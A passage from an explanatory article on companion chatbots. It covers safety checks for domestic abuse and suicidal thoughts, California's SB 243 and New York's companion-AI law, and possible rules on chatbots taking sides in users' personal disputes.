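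A developer could have the chatbot check for fear, threats and control before it suggests contacting the other person. If it finds them, it would stop trying to repair the relationship and help the user reach a domestic violence service or someone they trust. For users who express suicidal thoughts, Anthropic wants Claude to point towards human support where possible, including trusted friends or family. "Trusted" is an important condition, because some users are in danger from their family. A safety check will sometimes irritate people like Hannah, whose flatmate is merely thoughtless, but protecting users who are in danger is worth one unnecessary question.

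### What the law requires

California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It was signed in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. At least every three hours, it must remind the minor that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

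The law doesn't require chatbots to build users' skills, or companies to check whether chatbots weaken them. An earlier draft came slightly closer to the issue by restricting rewards given at unpredictable intervals, which can keep people coming back, but legislators removed that part. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also focuses on suicide risk and on reminding users that they aren't talking to a person.

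A law requiring chatbots to build users' skills would be hard to enforce, because there is no agreed test of whether a chatbot does this. Legislators could more easily require large companies to publish how often their chatbots take sides in personal disputes, as Anthropic did voluntarily. The existing reminders are meant for very long sessions, so they would do little for a 15-year-old in Hannah's position, who could describe the quarrel, get a verdict and send the message the chatbot wrote in under five minutes.
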